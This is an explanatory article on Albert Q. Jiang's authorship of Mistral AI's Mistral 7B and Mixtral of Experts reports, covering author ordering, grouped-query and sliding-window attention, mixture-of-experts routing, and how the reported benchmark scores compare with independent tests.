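# Albert Q. Jiang and the Mistral 7B and Mixtral of Experts reports

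## Albert Jiang's part in the two reports

Albert Qiaochu Jiang is an AI researcher at Mistral AI, a French company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots. His name is listed first on two of the company's early technical reports. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) presented a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and reported that it beat Llama 2 13B, a Meta model nearly twice its size, on every benchmark they ran. They posted the report on 10 October 2023. The model had been out since 27 September, according to the date on Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral 7B*.

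*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) followed on 8 January 2024. It describes Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model that stores 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one piece of text. Jiang and his colleagues reported that it matched or beat Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each came in two versions, one of them tuned to follow instructions. Mistral released all four under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and resell them for any purpose. Mistral retired Mistral 7B in March 2025 and recommends a newer small model in its place.

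Other researchers cite both reports as "Jiang et al.", because the usual citation styles give only the first author's name when the list is long. This can easily lead people to call Jiang the lead author. labindex, a web directory of AI laboratories, lists him as "lead author Mistral 7B & Mixtral". He may have been, but the order of the names is not evidence for it.

### The author order

Both reports list their authors alphabetically by first name, so Albert Jiang's place at the top doesn't show that he did most of the work, as it would in most of computer science. The 18 names on the Mistral 7B report run from Albert, Alexandre and Arthur to William, and the 26 on the Mixtral report run from Albert, Alexandre and Antoine to William.

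The 2023 list puts Lucile Saulnier before Lélio Renard Lavaud, which is out of alphabetical order. A simple computer sort would produce this error because it compares character codes, and "é" has a higher code than any unaccented letter. The Mixtral report has the two in the correct order and also puts Théophile before Thibaut, so whoever made that list presumably used better software or fixed it by hand. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) correctly lists Léonard before Lucile among its 19 core contributors, but its longer list of other contributors has the same kind of error, with Luyu before Lélio and Romain before Rémi. The 2023 order therefore looks like a sorting accident, and there is no reason to take it as ranking Saulnier above Renard Lavaud.

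The order of names on the two reports doesn't show whether Jiang was the lead author. "Albert" comes first alphabetically, so both lists would look the same if Mistral had sorted every author by first name or had put Jiang first as lead author and sorted the rest.

Later Mistral reports help to separate the two. The Magistral report covers the company's first reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Abhinav Rastogi heads its core list and Jiang comes second, which is where the alphabet puts them. Yet on a University of Cambridge page with a 2025 copyright date Jiang wrote, "I lead the reasoning team at Mistral AI." If the company moved leaders to the front, he would have been an obvious person to move. (This assumes that he already had the job in June 2025, when the report came out, and that leading the team meant leading the project. Neither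 is certain.)

*Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025), on audio models, names 14 core contributors, and *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), on small models, names four. Both reports also list core contributors alphabetically by first name, starting with Alexander H. Liu, and include Jiang among the other contributors. If Mistral put leaders first, the leader of Magistral, Voxtral and Ministral 3 must each time have been the core contributor whose first name came first alphabetically. If every core contributor was equally likely to lead, the chance of that is 1 in 19 × 14 × 4, or about one in a thousand. This estimate is crude, especially because Liu accounts for two of the three cases, but it strongly suggests that the order is simply alphabetical.

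Mistral has stated its rule for ordering names at least once. *Pixtral 12B* (Agrawal, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a report on a model that reads images as well as text, describes the team as "listed in alphabetical order by last name". That rule moves Jiang down to 14th of 42. The company changed which name it sorted by, which also changed the name that other people cite. The Ministral 3 report cites Magistral as "Rastogi et al.", but neither that citation nor "Jiang et al." shows how much of the work the named person did.

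Neither report separates core contributors from others, a distinction that would carry some information, and neither describes who did what. In the Mistral 7B report, the team thanked the cloud company CoreWeave for help with its computing cluster, and two outside programmers, Tri Dao and Daniel Haziza, for changes to attention software, but did not explain how the 18 authors divided the work.

### His documented role

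Jiang was still a doctoral student when both reports came out. He had studied engineering at Cambridge and taken a master's in computer science at Oxford, then returned to Cambridge to work on machine learning for theorem proving. On an undated University of Cambridge page from the third year of his PhD, he wrote that he worked part-time at Mistral and trained language models of 0.1 to 200 billion parameters. Mistral 7B and Mixtral are both within that range, but he did not name them. His part-time post makes it somewhat less likely that he led either project, but does not rule it out.

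Jiang gave his reasons for joining Mistral in *Thoughts*, a page of short essays on his own site. In a post of 18 December 2023, he wrote that he disliked having to choose, for his research, between "subpar open models and api calls", the latter meaning remote access to closed models. He wanted to make open models as good as the best closed ones. Mistral had released Mixtral some ten days earlier, but he did not describe his part in it. A year later, he wrote that he had recently defended his PhD and now worked full-time at Mistral on reasoning. That post does not describe his share of the two reports either, or explain how the team ordered its names.

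The nearest thing to a statement of Jiang's contribution is an undated speaker biography, *Albert Qiaochu Jiang*, on the events site of the Danish engineering newspaper Ingeniøren. It gives his title as Head of Formal Reasoning, describes him as a founding member of Mistral, and credits him with having "driven innovations in sparse pretraining", along with several later kinds of training. Sparse pretraining means training a model from scratch so that it uses only some of its parameters at a time. Mixtral works that way and Mistral 7B does not, so the phrase suggests a connection to Mixtral. This is limited evidence, because speakers or their employers usually supply such biographies, and Mistral has trained other sparse models since. The labindex directory lists the co-founders as Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, all authors on both reports, so "founding member" does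 not mean founder here.

Both before and since the two reports, Jiang has worked mainly on formal mathematics, in which proofs are written in a language that a computer can check line by line. The publication index dblp's *Albert Q. Jiang* lists him as first author in 2022 on *Thor*, which combines language models with automated theorem provers, and on *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, which uses ordinary written proofs to guide formal ones. Those author lists are not alphabetical, so first place probably has its usual meaning. Lample and Lacroix co-wrote the second paper before Mistral existed, which suggests how Jiang came to the company. His *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI* (September 2025) announced a new formal mathematics team there that includes him. The company's recent work in the area includes Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), a model that solved 587 of 672 problems from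 the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The announcement is signed "Leanstral Team" and names no individuals.

Jiang also lectured on Mixtral in Stanford's CS25 course in spring 2024. Class Central's *Demystifying Mixtral of Experts* summarises the lecture as covering the model's design and how it picks its "experts", the interchangeable blocks that give the report its title. Giving such a lecture takes close knowledge of the work, but it doesn't establish that he led it. Devendra Chaplot, another author on both reports, presented Mistral 7B and Mixtral at a developers' conference the same year, as AI Engineer recorded, and nobody infers from this that he was the lead author.

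Mistral 7B lists Jiang as one of 18 authors, and Mixtral of Experts lists him as one of 26. He probably helped train Mixtral, but someone on the team would have to explain who did what for us to know more.

### Basic concepts

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Mistral 7B and Mixtral each have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes the probabilities using learned numbers called *parameters*, or weights, which together make up the model.

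Both models are *transformers*, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. In both models, the list has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention step followed by a feedforward block.

*Attention* is the step in which a token draws information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three shorter lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including that point, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. For the token at position *i*:

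$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a query or key, 128 in both models. A close match between a query and a key gives a large weight, so that token's value contributes more to the result. Each layer does this 32 times in parallel, with different queries, and each computation is called a *head*. The sum runs over all the earlier tokens, so long texts take a lot of computation.

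The *feedforward block* then processes each token separately. It expands the token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, then reduces them to 4,096 again. Most of the parameters are in this block. In Mistral 7B, it has three grids of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, which over 32 layers add up to about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly seven billion parameters.

A *base model* has learned only to predict text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. An *instruct model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, Jiang and colleagues did this further training using only public datasets and described the result as a "simple and preliminary demonstration".

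*Open weights* means that anyone can download the parameters and run or retrain the model on their own machines, though the training data and code may still be secret. When the Mixtral report appeared, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024), in *9th January 2024*, found it "unsurprising but disappointing" that the report contained nothing about the model's training data.

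## How Mistral 7B reduced the cost of attention

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. Mistral 7B has about 7.3 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 14.6 billion bytes. The A100, a common data-centre chip in 2023, reads roughly 2 trillion bytes a second, so reading them all takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only about a twentieth of a millisecond, so the chip spends most of its time reading from memory.

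Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read the parameters once and apply them to every user's next token. But attention also requires the chip to read data that users with different texts can't share. Each new token needs the keys and values of the earlier ones, which the software stores in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows with every token, and in standard attention the chip reads all of it to produce the next one. Loading this cache is the bottleneck in text generation, according to the release notes for FlashAttention, a widely used attention program (PyPI, *Flash Attention*).

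### Grouped-query attention

In standard attention, each head in a layer has its own query, key and value for every token. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads share one key and one value per token but keep their own queries, so they can still focus on different tokens. Mistral 7B divides the 32 query heads in each layer into 8 groups of four.

The cache then holds 8 keys and 8 values per token in each layer instead of 32 of each. A key or value is a list of 128 numbers, there are 32 layers, and each number takes two bytes:

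$$2\times 8\times 128\times 32\times 2\ \text{bytes}=131{,}072\ \text{bytes}=128\ \text{KiB per token}$$

With 32 sets of keys and values, the cache would take 512 KiB per token. For a text of 32,768 tokens, Mistral 7B's cache takes 4 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes) instead of 16 GiB, which is more than the model's parameters take up.

Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues at Google introduced the technique in *GQA* (2023) to improve on an older method in which all the heads share a single key and value, which is fast but can reduce a model's quality and make its training unstable. They took a large version of Google's T5 model, averaged the keys and values within each group, and trained the result for another 5% of the original training steps. They then tested it on summarisation, translation and question answering. The original model took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average.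 With one shared set of keys and values, it took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. With eight sets, it was nearly as fast, at 0.28 seconds, and almost matched the original's quality, scoring 47.1.

T5 reads its input with one stack of layers and writes its output with another, whereas Mistral 7B has a single stack. Ainslie and colleagues did not test any single-stack models, though they expected grouping to have a bigger advantage over full sharing in such models. They also expected grouping to suit large models best, and Mistral applied it to a small one. Jiang and colleagues did not report results for a version of Mistral 7B with 32 sets, so their scores show that a good model can use grouping, but not how much grouping lowered its quality.

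### Sliding-window attention

Grouping makes the cache four times smaller, but the cache still grows with the text. *Sliding-window attention* limits its size. In each layer of Mistral 7B, a token attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, including itself. The work per token stops growing once the text reaches that length, so the total work of attention grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. In the launch announcement, Jiang and colleagues said they originally tried the window to save this computation.

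The window also saves memory, because the model never needs a key or value again once it is more than 4,096 tokens old. Mistral's software uses a *rolling buffer*, a cache with 4,096 slots in which position *i* goes into slot *i* mod 4,096, the remainder after dividing by 4,096. Position 10,000, for example, goes into slot 1,808 and overwrites position 5,904, which has just left the window. The cache never exceeds 0.5 GiB:

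| Design | Cache at 8,192 tokens | Cache at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 sets of keys and values, full attention | 4 GiB | 16 GiB |
| 8 sets, full attention | 1 GiB | 4 GiB |
| 8 sets, 4,096-token window | 0.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB |

Jiang and colleagues emphasised that the buffer cuts the cache's memory use eightfold at 32,000 tokens, but they listed the model's context length, the amount of text it is meant to handle, as 8,192 tokens. At that length the buffer cuts the cache's memory use by half. They also wrote that the buffer does not affect the model's quality, which is true only because the model could not have used the discarded entries anyway. They did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one that had full attention, so it is unclear whether the window itself makes the model worse.

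Software has to delete old keys and values to get the memory saving. According to *sliding window attention*, a page on Sebastian Raschka's site, a program that applies the window but keeps every key and value saves arithmetic but little memory. The page also includes a warning that deleting old entries changes the output of a model that was trained with full attention and given a window later.

Unlike the text the model writes, the user's prompt is known in advance, so the model can process many of its tokens at once and fill the cache before it starts writing. Processing a very long prompt all at once would take a lot of memory, so Mistral's software splits it into chunks, which can be as long as the window. With chunks of that length, a prompt of 16,384 tokens makes four. Each token attends to the earlier tokens in its own chunk and to any cached tokens from the previous chunk that are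 still within its window. In the third chunk, the first token's window falls almost entirely in the second chunk, while the last token's window covers only the third.

Jiang and colleagues reported that windowed attention ran twice as fast as full attention on 16,000 tokens. This is plausible because, over 16,384 tokens, full attention makes about 134 million query-key comparisons per head and layer, 2.3 times the roughly 59 million that windowed attention makes. The speedup probably applies only to the attention step. Attention accounts for about a quarter of the model's arithmetic at this length, so the whole model would speed up much less.

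The speed also depended on new code for sliding-window attention, which Mistral contributed to FlashAttention 2.3. The release notes thank Mistral, "in particular Timothée Lacroix", for the contribution. This is one of the few places where anyone has credited a specific part of the work on Mistral 7B to one author.

The sliding window also predates Mistral 7B. Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, combined a local pattern, in which a token attends to its recent neighbours, with another that reaches selected tokens further back. They chose the patterns so that information could get from any position to any later one in a couple of steps. They mentioned that local layers alone might suit some kinds of data, but did not pursue this. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, used a sliding window and let a few chosen tokens attend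 to the whole text. For language modelling, they left out this full-text attention and varied the window size by layer. In a small test, windows that widened from the bottom layer to the top worked slightly better than a fixed window.

Mistral 7B uses the simplest version of sliding-window attention, with the same window in every layer and no long-distance connections. Mistral combined this with grouped-query attention in a model that beat larger ones on benchmarks, and released it with fast code that anyone could use. That made both techniques much easier to adopt, but it is more an engineering achievement than a new idea about attention.

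### How far back the model can see

Jiang and colleagues put Mistral 7B's "theoretical attention span" at about 131,000 tokens. A token in the top layer attends to the previous 4,096 tokens, which have already gathered information from up to 4,096 tokens further back in the layer below. Repeating this through all 32 layers gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. The formula, which Beltagy and colleagues had used before, gives the maximum distance that information could travel but doesn't measure how much of it would arrive.

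Guangxuan Xiao argued in 2025 that very little would. The summary in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective range at a fixed multiple of the window, however many layers the model has. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) works through the argument, which rests on the *residual connection*. This is a path that carries a token's numbers around the attention step unchanged, so that the layer adds the result of attention to them instead of replacing them. Xiao treats the sum as a weighted average:

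$$h_t^{(\ell)} = a\,h_t^{(\ell-1)} + (1-a)\,\text{Attention}(h^{(\ell-1)})_t$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers for token *t* after layer *ℓ*, and *a* is the share of the signal that the residual connection carries, typically 0.9 to 0.99. Information from other tokens can enter only through the second term, so each hop from one token to another multiplies it by 1 − *a*. With a window of *W* tokens, a signal from *d* tokens back needs at least *d*/*W* hops, which gives the bound:

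$$\text{influence}(d)\le C\,(1-a)^{d/W}$$

If a signal stops being useful when it falls to 1% of its original strength, its range is 4.6*W* / (−ln(1 − *a*)), or about 1.5 windows for *a* = 0.95 and 2 windows for *a* = 0.9. For Mistral 7B, that would be roughly 6,300 to 8,200 tokens, a small fraction of 131,000.

This is a simplified model, not a measurement of Mistral 7B. It assumes a token attends equally to everything in its window, but real attention heads can concentrate on a few relevant tokens and so might pass a particular fact much further. It also assumes that *a* is the same in every layer and that the constant *C* does not grow with depth.

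The assumption about *C* looks wrong, because a signal that needs three hops can make them in any three of the 32 layers, and there are 4,960 ways to choose those layers. If we add up all the paths in Xiao's model with 32 layers and *a* = 0.9, about 31% of the influence on a token comes from more than two windows back. With *a* = 0.99, only about 2% comes from more than one window back. So depth extends the range, but how far depends heavily on *a*. The model still doesn't support the 131,000 figure. Even with *a* = 0.9, only about two millionths of the influence comes from more than eight windows back, which is a quarter of the claimed span.

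An experiment on another model gave a result between the two estimates. In *PowerAttention*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the 28-layer model Qwen2-7B a window of about 2,300 tokens. They trained it further, then taught it to find a passkey hidden in a long text. It did well on texts of up to 12,000 tokens and much worse at 16,000. In texts of 32,000 tokens, it could not find passkeys in the first half. They estimated that the signal had faded to almost nothing after six layers, or about six windows. That is three times the upper end of Xiao's range and about a fifth of the theoretical span.

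They also measured how well the model predicted the text of books, using *perplexity* (lower is better). With full attention, perplexity fell from 9.77 to 9.42 as the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the window, it stayed almost flat, going from 9.94 to 9.97, so the windowed model apparently didn't benefit from the longer text.

The most direct evidence on Mistral 7B itself comes from Fu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models*. They ran it and three other models on a book, with windows of various sizes, and found that all four predicted best within the length of text they had trained on. The result isn't conclusive, because they tested only one book and were proposing a rival design, but it counts against the Mistral 7B report's claim that the window lets the model "effectively handle sequences of arbitrary length".

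### What later models kept

Mistral soon stopped using the sliding window. In the Mixtral report, Jiang and colleagues described a "fully dense context length of 32k tokens", meaning that every token can attend directly to all earlier ones. In a retrieval test, Mixtral found a hidden passkey every time, wherever it was in the text. The Mistral 7B report has no such test. Hugging Face's documentation lists sliding-window attention among Mixtral's features, but the model's own report is the better authority.

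The next version of Mistral 7B also dropped sliding-window attention. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* lists a context of 32,000 tokens, up from 8,000, and "No Sliding-Window Attention", but gives no reason. Grouping had already cut the cache for 32,768 tokens to 4 GiB, so the window may have been dropped because many users had enough memory to give the model direct access to the whole text. Mixtral kept the grouping, with the same 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values.

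Longer texts have since made windows attractive again. In 2026, Mistral AI's *known limitations* lists models that accept 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the longer length, a model with Mistral 7B's layers and full attention would need a 32 GiB cache for each conversation. Designers now usually alternate windowed layers with full-attention ones, as SemiAnalysis' *Sliding window attention* describes, so that some layers can still attend directly to distant tokens. This design is closer to the mixed patterns of 2019 than to Mistral 7B. If a quarter of Mistral 7B's layers had full attention and the rest kept the window, its cache at 32,768 tokens would be about 1.4 GiB, compared with 4 GiB if every layer had full attention.

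*Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, a 2026 conference paper, cites recent findings that such mixtures outperform either kind of layer alone. Its experiments pair windowed layers with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the text. In these experiments, a larger window made the model worse at long texts, because it could rely on the window and learned to use its long-term memory less effectively.

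Mixing the layers does not guarantee good results. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of Qwen2-7B with full attention in two of every seven layers and sliding-window attention in the rest. On RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks, it averaged 34.9 at 32,000 tokens, while the original model with full attention scored 79.2. However, they converted a finished model with fairly little extra training, and a model trained with mixed layers from the start might do much better.

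## Mixtral's mixture of experts, and how both reports' scores held up

Apart from returning to full attention, Mixtral differs from Mistral 7B mainly in its feedforward blocks. Each layer has eight instead of one, but uses only two for each token. This design is called a *sparse mixture of experts*. Each feedforward block is an *expert*, and a small learned component, the *router*, picks the experts for each token.

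### One layer, step by step

After the attention step, a token is a list *x* of 4,096 numbers. The router multiplies it by a learned grid *W* of 4,096 by 8 numbers, which gives eight scores, one per expert. The layer keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to one, using a softmax. It then runs those two experts on the token and adds their weighted outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top 2}} w_i\,E_i(x),\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j\in\text{top 2}}\exp(s_j)},\qquad s=xW$$

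Here *s* is the list of scores and *E* is what an expert computes. Suppose experts 3 and 6 have the highest scores, 2 and 1. Their weights are e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and e/(e² + e) = 0.27, so the output is 0.73 times expert 3's result plus 0.27 times expert 6's. The other six experts get a weight of zero, so the model skips them. Each of the 32 layers has its own router and eight experts, so Mixtral has 256 experts in all, and each token passes through 64 of them.

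The router is trained along with the rest of the model. If it sends tokens to only a few experts early on, only those experts improve, and the router becomes even more likely to choose them. In *OLMoE*, a report on a mixture-of-experts model with public training data and code, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) tried training without any correction for this. The first layer soon sent every token to a single expert, and most of the others stayed unused. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use during training. The Mixtral report doesn't mention one, though Mistral very likely used something similar.

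### Why "8x7B" is not 56 billion

The name suggests eight models of seven billion parameters each, or 56 billion in total. But only the feedforward blocks come in eights, and the experts in a layer share everything else. An expert is the same size as one of Mistral 7B's feedforward blocks, which is 3 × 4,096 × 14,336, or 176 million parameters. The rest of the count follows from the dimensions in the report:

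| Part | Parameters stored | Parameters used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (8 stored, 2 used, in each of 32 layers) | 45.10 billion | 11.27 billion |
| Attention | 1.34 billion | 1.34 billion |
| Conversion of tokens to numbers and back | 0.26 billion | 0.26 billion |
| Routers | 0.001 billion | 0.001 billion |
| Total | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

The mistake is common even among researchers who work on the model. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), for example, described Mixtral as having 56 billion parameters in *Who Does What in Deep Learning*.

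Mixtral uses 12.9 billion active parameters for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. But all 46.7 billion parameters have to be in memory, because the router might pick any expert for the next token. At two bytes each, they take up 93 gigabytes, which is too much for a single 80-gigabyte A100. An ordinary 13-billion-parameter model would need only 26 gigabytes. Jiang and colleagues wrote that memory use depends on the total parameter count and that routing adds some overhead.

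The saving also changes with the number of users. With one user, the chip reads only the two chosen experts in each layer to produce a token. With 16 users, the router picks different experts for different tokens, and if its choices were random and even, the chip would read about 99% of the experts at every step. It would still do much less arithmetic than an ordinary model of Mixtral's full size requires, which is why the design suits services with many simultaneous users.

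Mistral didn't publish a comparison between Mixtral and an ordinary model trained on the same data, so we can't tell from Mixtral's scores how much the experts helped. Muennighoff and colleagues ran such a comparison on a smaller scale, training an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion. The mixture-of-experts model matched the ordinary model's final performance after about a third as many tokens. It processed tokens more slowly because of its size, so the saving in training time was closer to half.

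Mistral's later models use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token than Mixtral, which uses 28%. Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) uses about 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters, or about 6%, and Mistral Small 4 (March 2026) uses about 6 billion of 119 billion, or about 5%.

### What the experts do

Jiang and colleagues found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that Mixtral's routers selected for it. They counted the selections in the first, middle and last layers for different kinds of text. The routers used the experts in very similar proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems.

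They did find some patterns in syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent lines of code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert about 24 to 28% of the time, depending on the kind of text, whereas random choice would give 12.5%. In the first layer the figure was only 14 to 15%. A system short of memory can take advantage of this repetition by keeping recently used experts loaded, since the next token may need them too.

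Mixtral's experts did not divide up the topics, possibly because they began as copies of one another. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that Mistral had built Mixtral by *upcycling* Mistral 7B. In upcycling, developers copy a finished model's feedforward block once for each expert, add new routers and continue training. Because the experts start out identical, they may never grow very far apart. Muennighoff and colleagues compared Mixtral with their own model, which they had trained from scratch. In their model, one expert in the first layer handled nearly all the text from scientific papers, while Mixtral used its experts almost evenly for every kind of text.

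The Mixtral report doesn't say whether Mistral did this. It would have been easy, since the two models have matching dimensions, and it would help explain how Mixtral came out only about ten weeks after Mistral 7B. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from controlled experiments on smaller models with Mixtral's layout of eight experts, two per token. Models trained from scratch developed experts for Japanese, English or code, while models whose experts started as plain copies did not. However, most of the copied experts went nearly unused unless the training balanced each layer separately, whereas Mixtral's routing is even.

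Another possible explanation is a penalty for uneven use, which pushes the router towards using all experts equally. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that this could prevent specialisation, but it can't be the full explanation, because they used such a penalty themselves and their experts still specialised. However, their model had 64 small experts per layer and Mixtral has eight large ones, which weakens the comparison. Upcycling is therefore a plausible guess about Mixtral, but the routing patterns alone can't confirm it. A better test would be to compare Mixtral's parameters directly with Mistral 7B's, which anyone can do because both models are public.

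Later work complicates the finding that Mixtral's experts don't specialise. Dixit and colleagues removed experts in many combinations and measured how well the model could still do arithmetic, identify languages and name capital cities. In the first six layers, the same experts mattered for all these tasks. In later layers, different tasks depended on different experts. This doesn't contradict the routing analysis, because a router can use two experts equally often even if only one of them affects the answer.

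They also found that some experts mattered much more than others. Removing one particular expert in the first layer cut average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Mixtral started with about 65% accuracy. It lost only 14% of that accuracy when they removed 70 of the least useful experts, but all of it when they removed the 40 most useful. Many experts therefore seem to be redundant, as one would expect if they began as copies, though redundancy could arise in other ways.

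Jiang discussed specialisation in his 2024 Stanford lecture. The available account, Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), is an automatic summary that misspells his name and garbles several figures, so its wording may not be his. According to Recall, he said that specialisation is less straightforward than people might think and needs much more research. He also stressed that Mixtral has 32 × 8 experts rather than eight, and that the experts in different layers are fairly independent. The summary includes a remark that learned routing may not be much better than sending tokens to experts at random.

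### The reported scores

Both reports compare Mistral's models mainly with Meta's Llama 2 family, which was the leading set of open-weight models in 2023. Jiang and colleagues ran all of these models through their own tests. The Mixtral report includes these scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 55.6 | 62.5 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
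| HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation) | 80.7 | 81.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 72.9 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 35.4 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.0 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 34.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |

Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 13B on 11 of the report's 12 benchmarks, and Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B on nine. The leads were largest in code and mathematics. Mixtral also beat Llama 2 70B by 3 to 8 points on each of three tests in French, German, Spanish and Italian. These results are impressive for models that needed much less computation per token, but they don't quite match the claims in the reports' text.

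Jiang and colleagues claimed that Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 13B on every benchmark, but on TriviaQA it led by only 69.9% to 69.6%. When they reran the test for the Mixtral report, both scores fell and Llama 2 13B led, 64.0% to 62.5%. They did not explain the change. Mistral 7B's weakness on this test makes sense, because a small model has less room to store facts. In the first report, they had already estimated that it performed like a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning, but only 1.9 times its size on knowledge.

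The Mixtral report's abstract has a similar overstatement. It says Mixtral matches or beats Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on all benchmarks, while the introduction says "most". The introduction is right, because Mixtral trailed Llama 2 70B by 1.0 point on HellaSwag, 3.2 on WinoGrande and 1.5 on TriviaQA. The smaller gaps could count as matches, but the WinoGrande gap is too large, at more than four times Mixtral's lead on MMLU.

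Scores also depend heavily on the testing method. The 74.4% on GSM8K comes from having Mixtral answer each problem eight times and taking the most common answer. With a single attempt and fewer worked examples in the prompt, it got 58.4% and Llama 2 70B got 53.6%. Other researchers' tests broadly support the reported scores. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 64.0% for Mistral 7B on MMLU, slightly higher than either of Mistral's own figures.

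The comparison with GPT-3.5 is weaker. Mixtral scored higher on five of seven tests, usually by about a point, and slightly lower on the other two. But Jiang and colleagues named the version of GPT-3.5 for only one of the tests, and five of the other scores match scores OpenAI published in March 2023. OpenAI updated the model several times after that. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% on GSM8K when Scale AI, a data company, tested it in 2024, ten points more than the instruct version of Mixtral.

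### What people preferred

Benchmarks with fixed answers are poor measures of how pleasant or useful a chatbot is, so both reports also include votes by people who compared two anonymous answers. In October 2023, voters on one website preferred the instruct version of Mistral 7B to Llama 2 13B Chat by 5,020 votes (55%) to 4,143. On Chatbot Arena, a larger site that turns such votes into ratings, the Mistral model had 1031 points and the Llama model 1012. Two other 13-billion-parameter models, WizardLM and Vicuna, had higher ratings than both.

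Mixtral's instruct version had 1121 points on 22 December 2023, just ahead of Claude 2.1 and the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had 1117, and well ahead of Llama 2 70B Chat at 1077. At those scores, voters would prefer Mixtral to Llama about 56% of the time, but to either of the other two only 50.6% of the time, which is almost an even split. Jiang and colleagues also called Mixtral the best open-weight model "by a large margin", but two other open-weight models had 1110 points, so voters would prefer Mixtral to them only about 52% of the time. GPT-4 and two older versions of Claude scored higher than all of these models.

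### A test with new problems

High benchmark scores can mislead if a model has seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept this new set, GSM1k, private. It was no harder for humans, who solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k has therefore probably adapted to GSM8K in some way.

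| Model | GSM8K (old problems) | GSM1k (new problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 23.6% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Mixtral | 59.1% | 55.7% |

Both Mistral models lost about three points, while the Llama models hardly changed. Mistral 7B still beat Llama 2 13B on the new problems, by 12 points instead of 15. Mixtral's lead over Llama 2 70B shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3, which with 1,205 problems could easily be chance. A chart in the same paper has slightly different scores (Mixtral falls from 57.8% to 53.0% and Llama 2 70B from 53.8% to 51.6%), but the lead shrinks by about the same amount.

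The drops for these two models are each too small to be convincing alone, and they varied with the prompt. With worked examples that did not come from GSM8K, Mixtral and Mistral 7B each lost only about one point. But almost all of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from this pattern that the family had overfitted to GSM8K. They also concluded that its models could still reason, and were among the strongest open models even after allowing for the overfitting.

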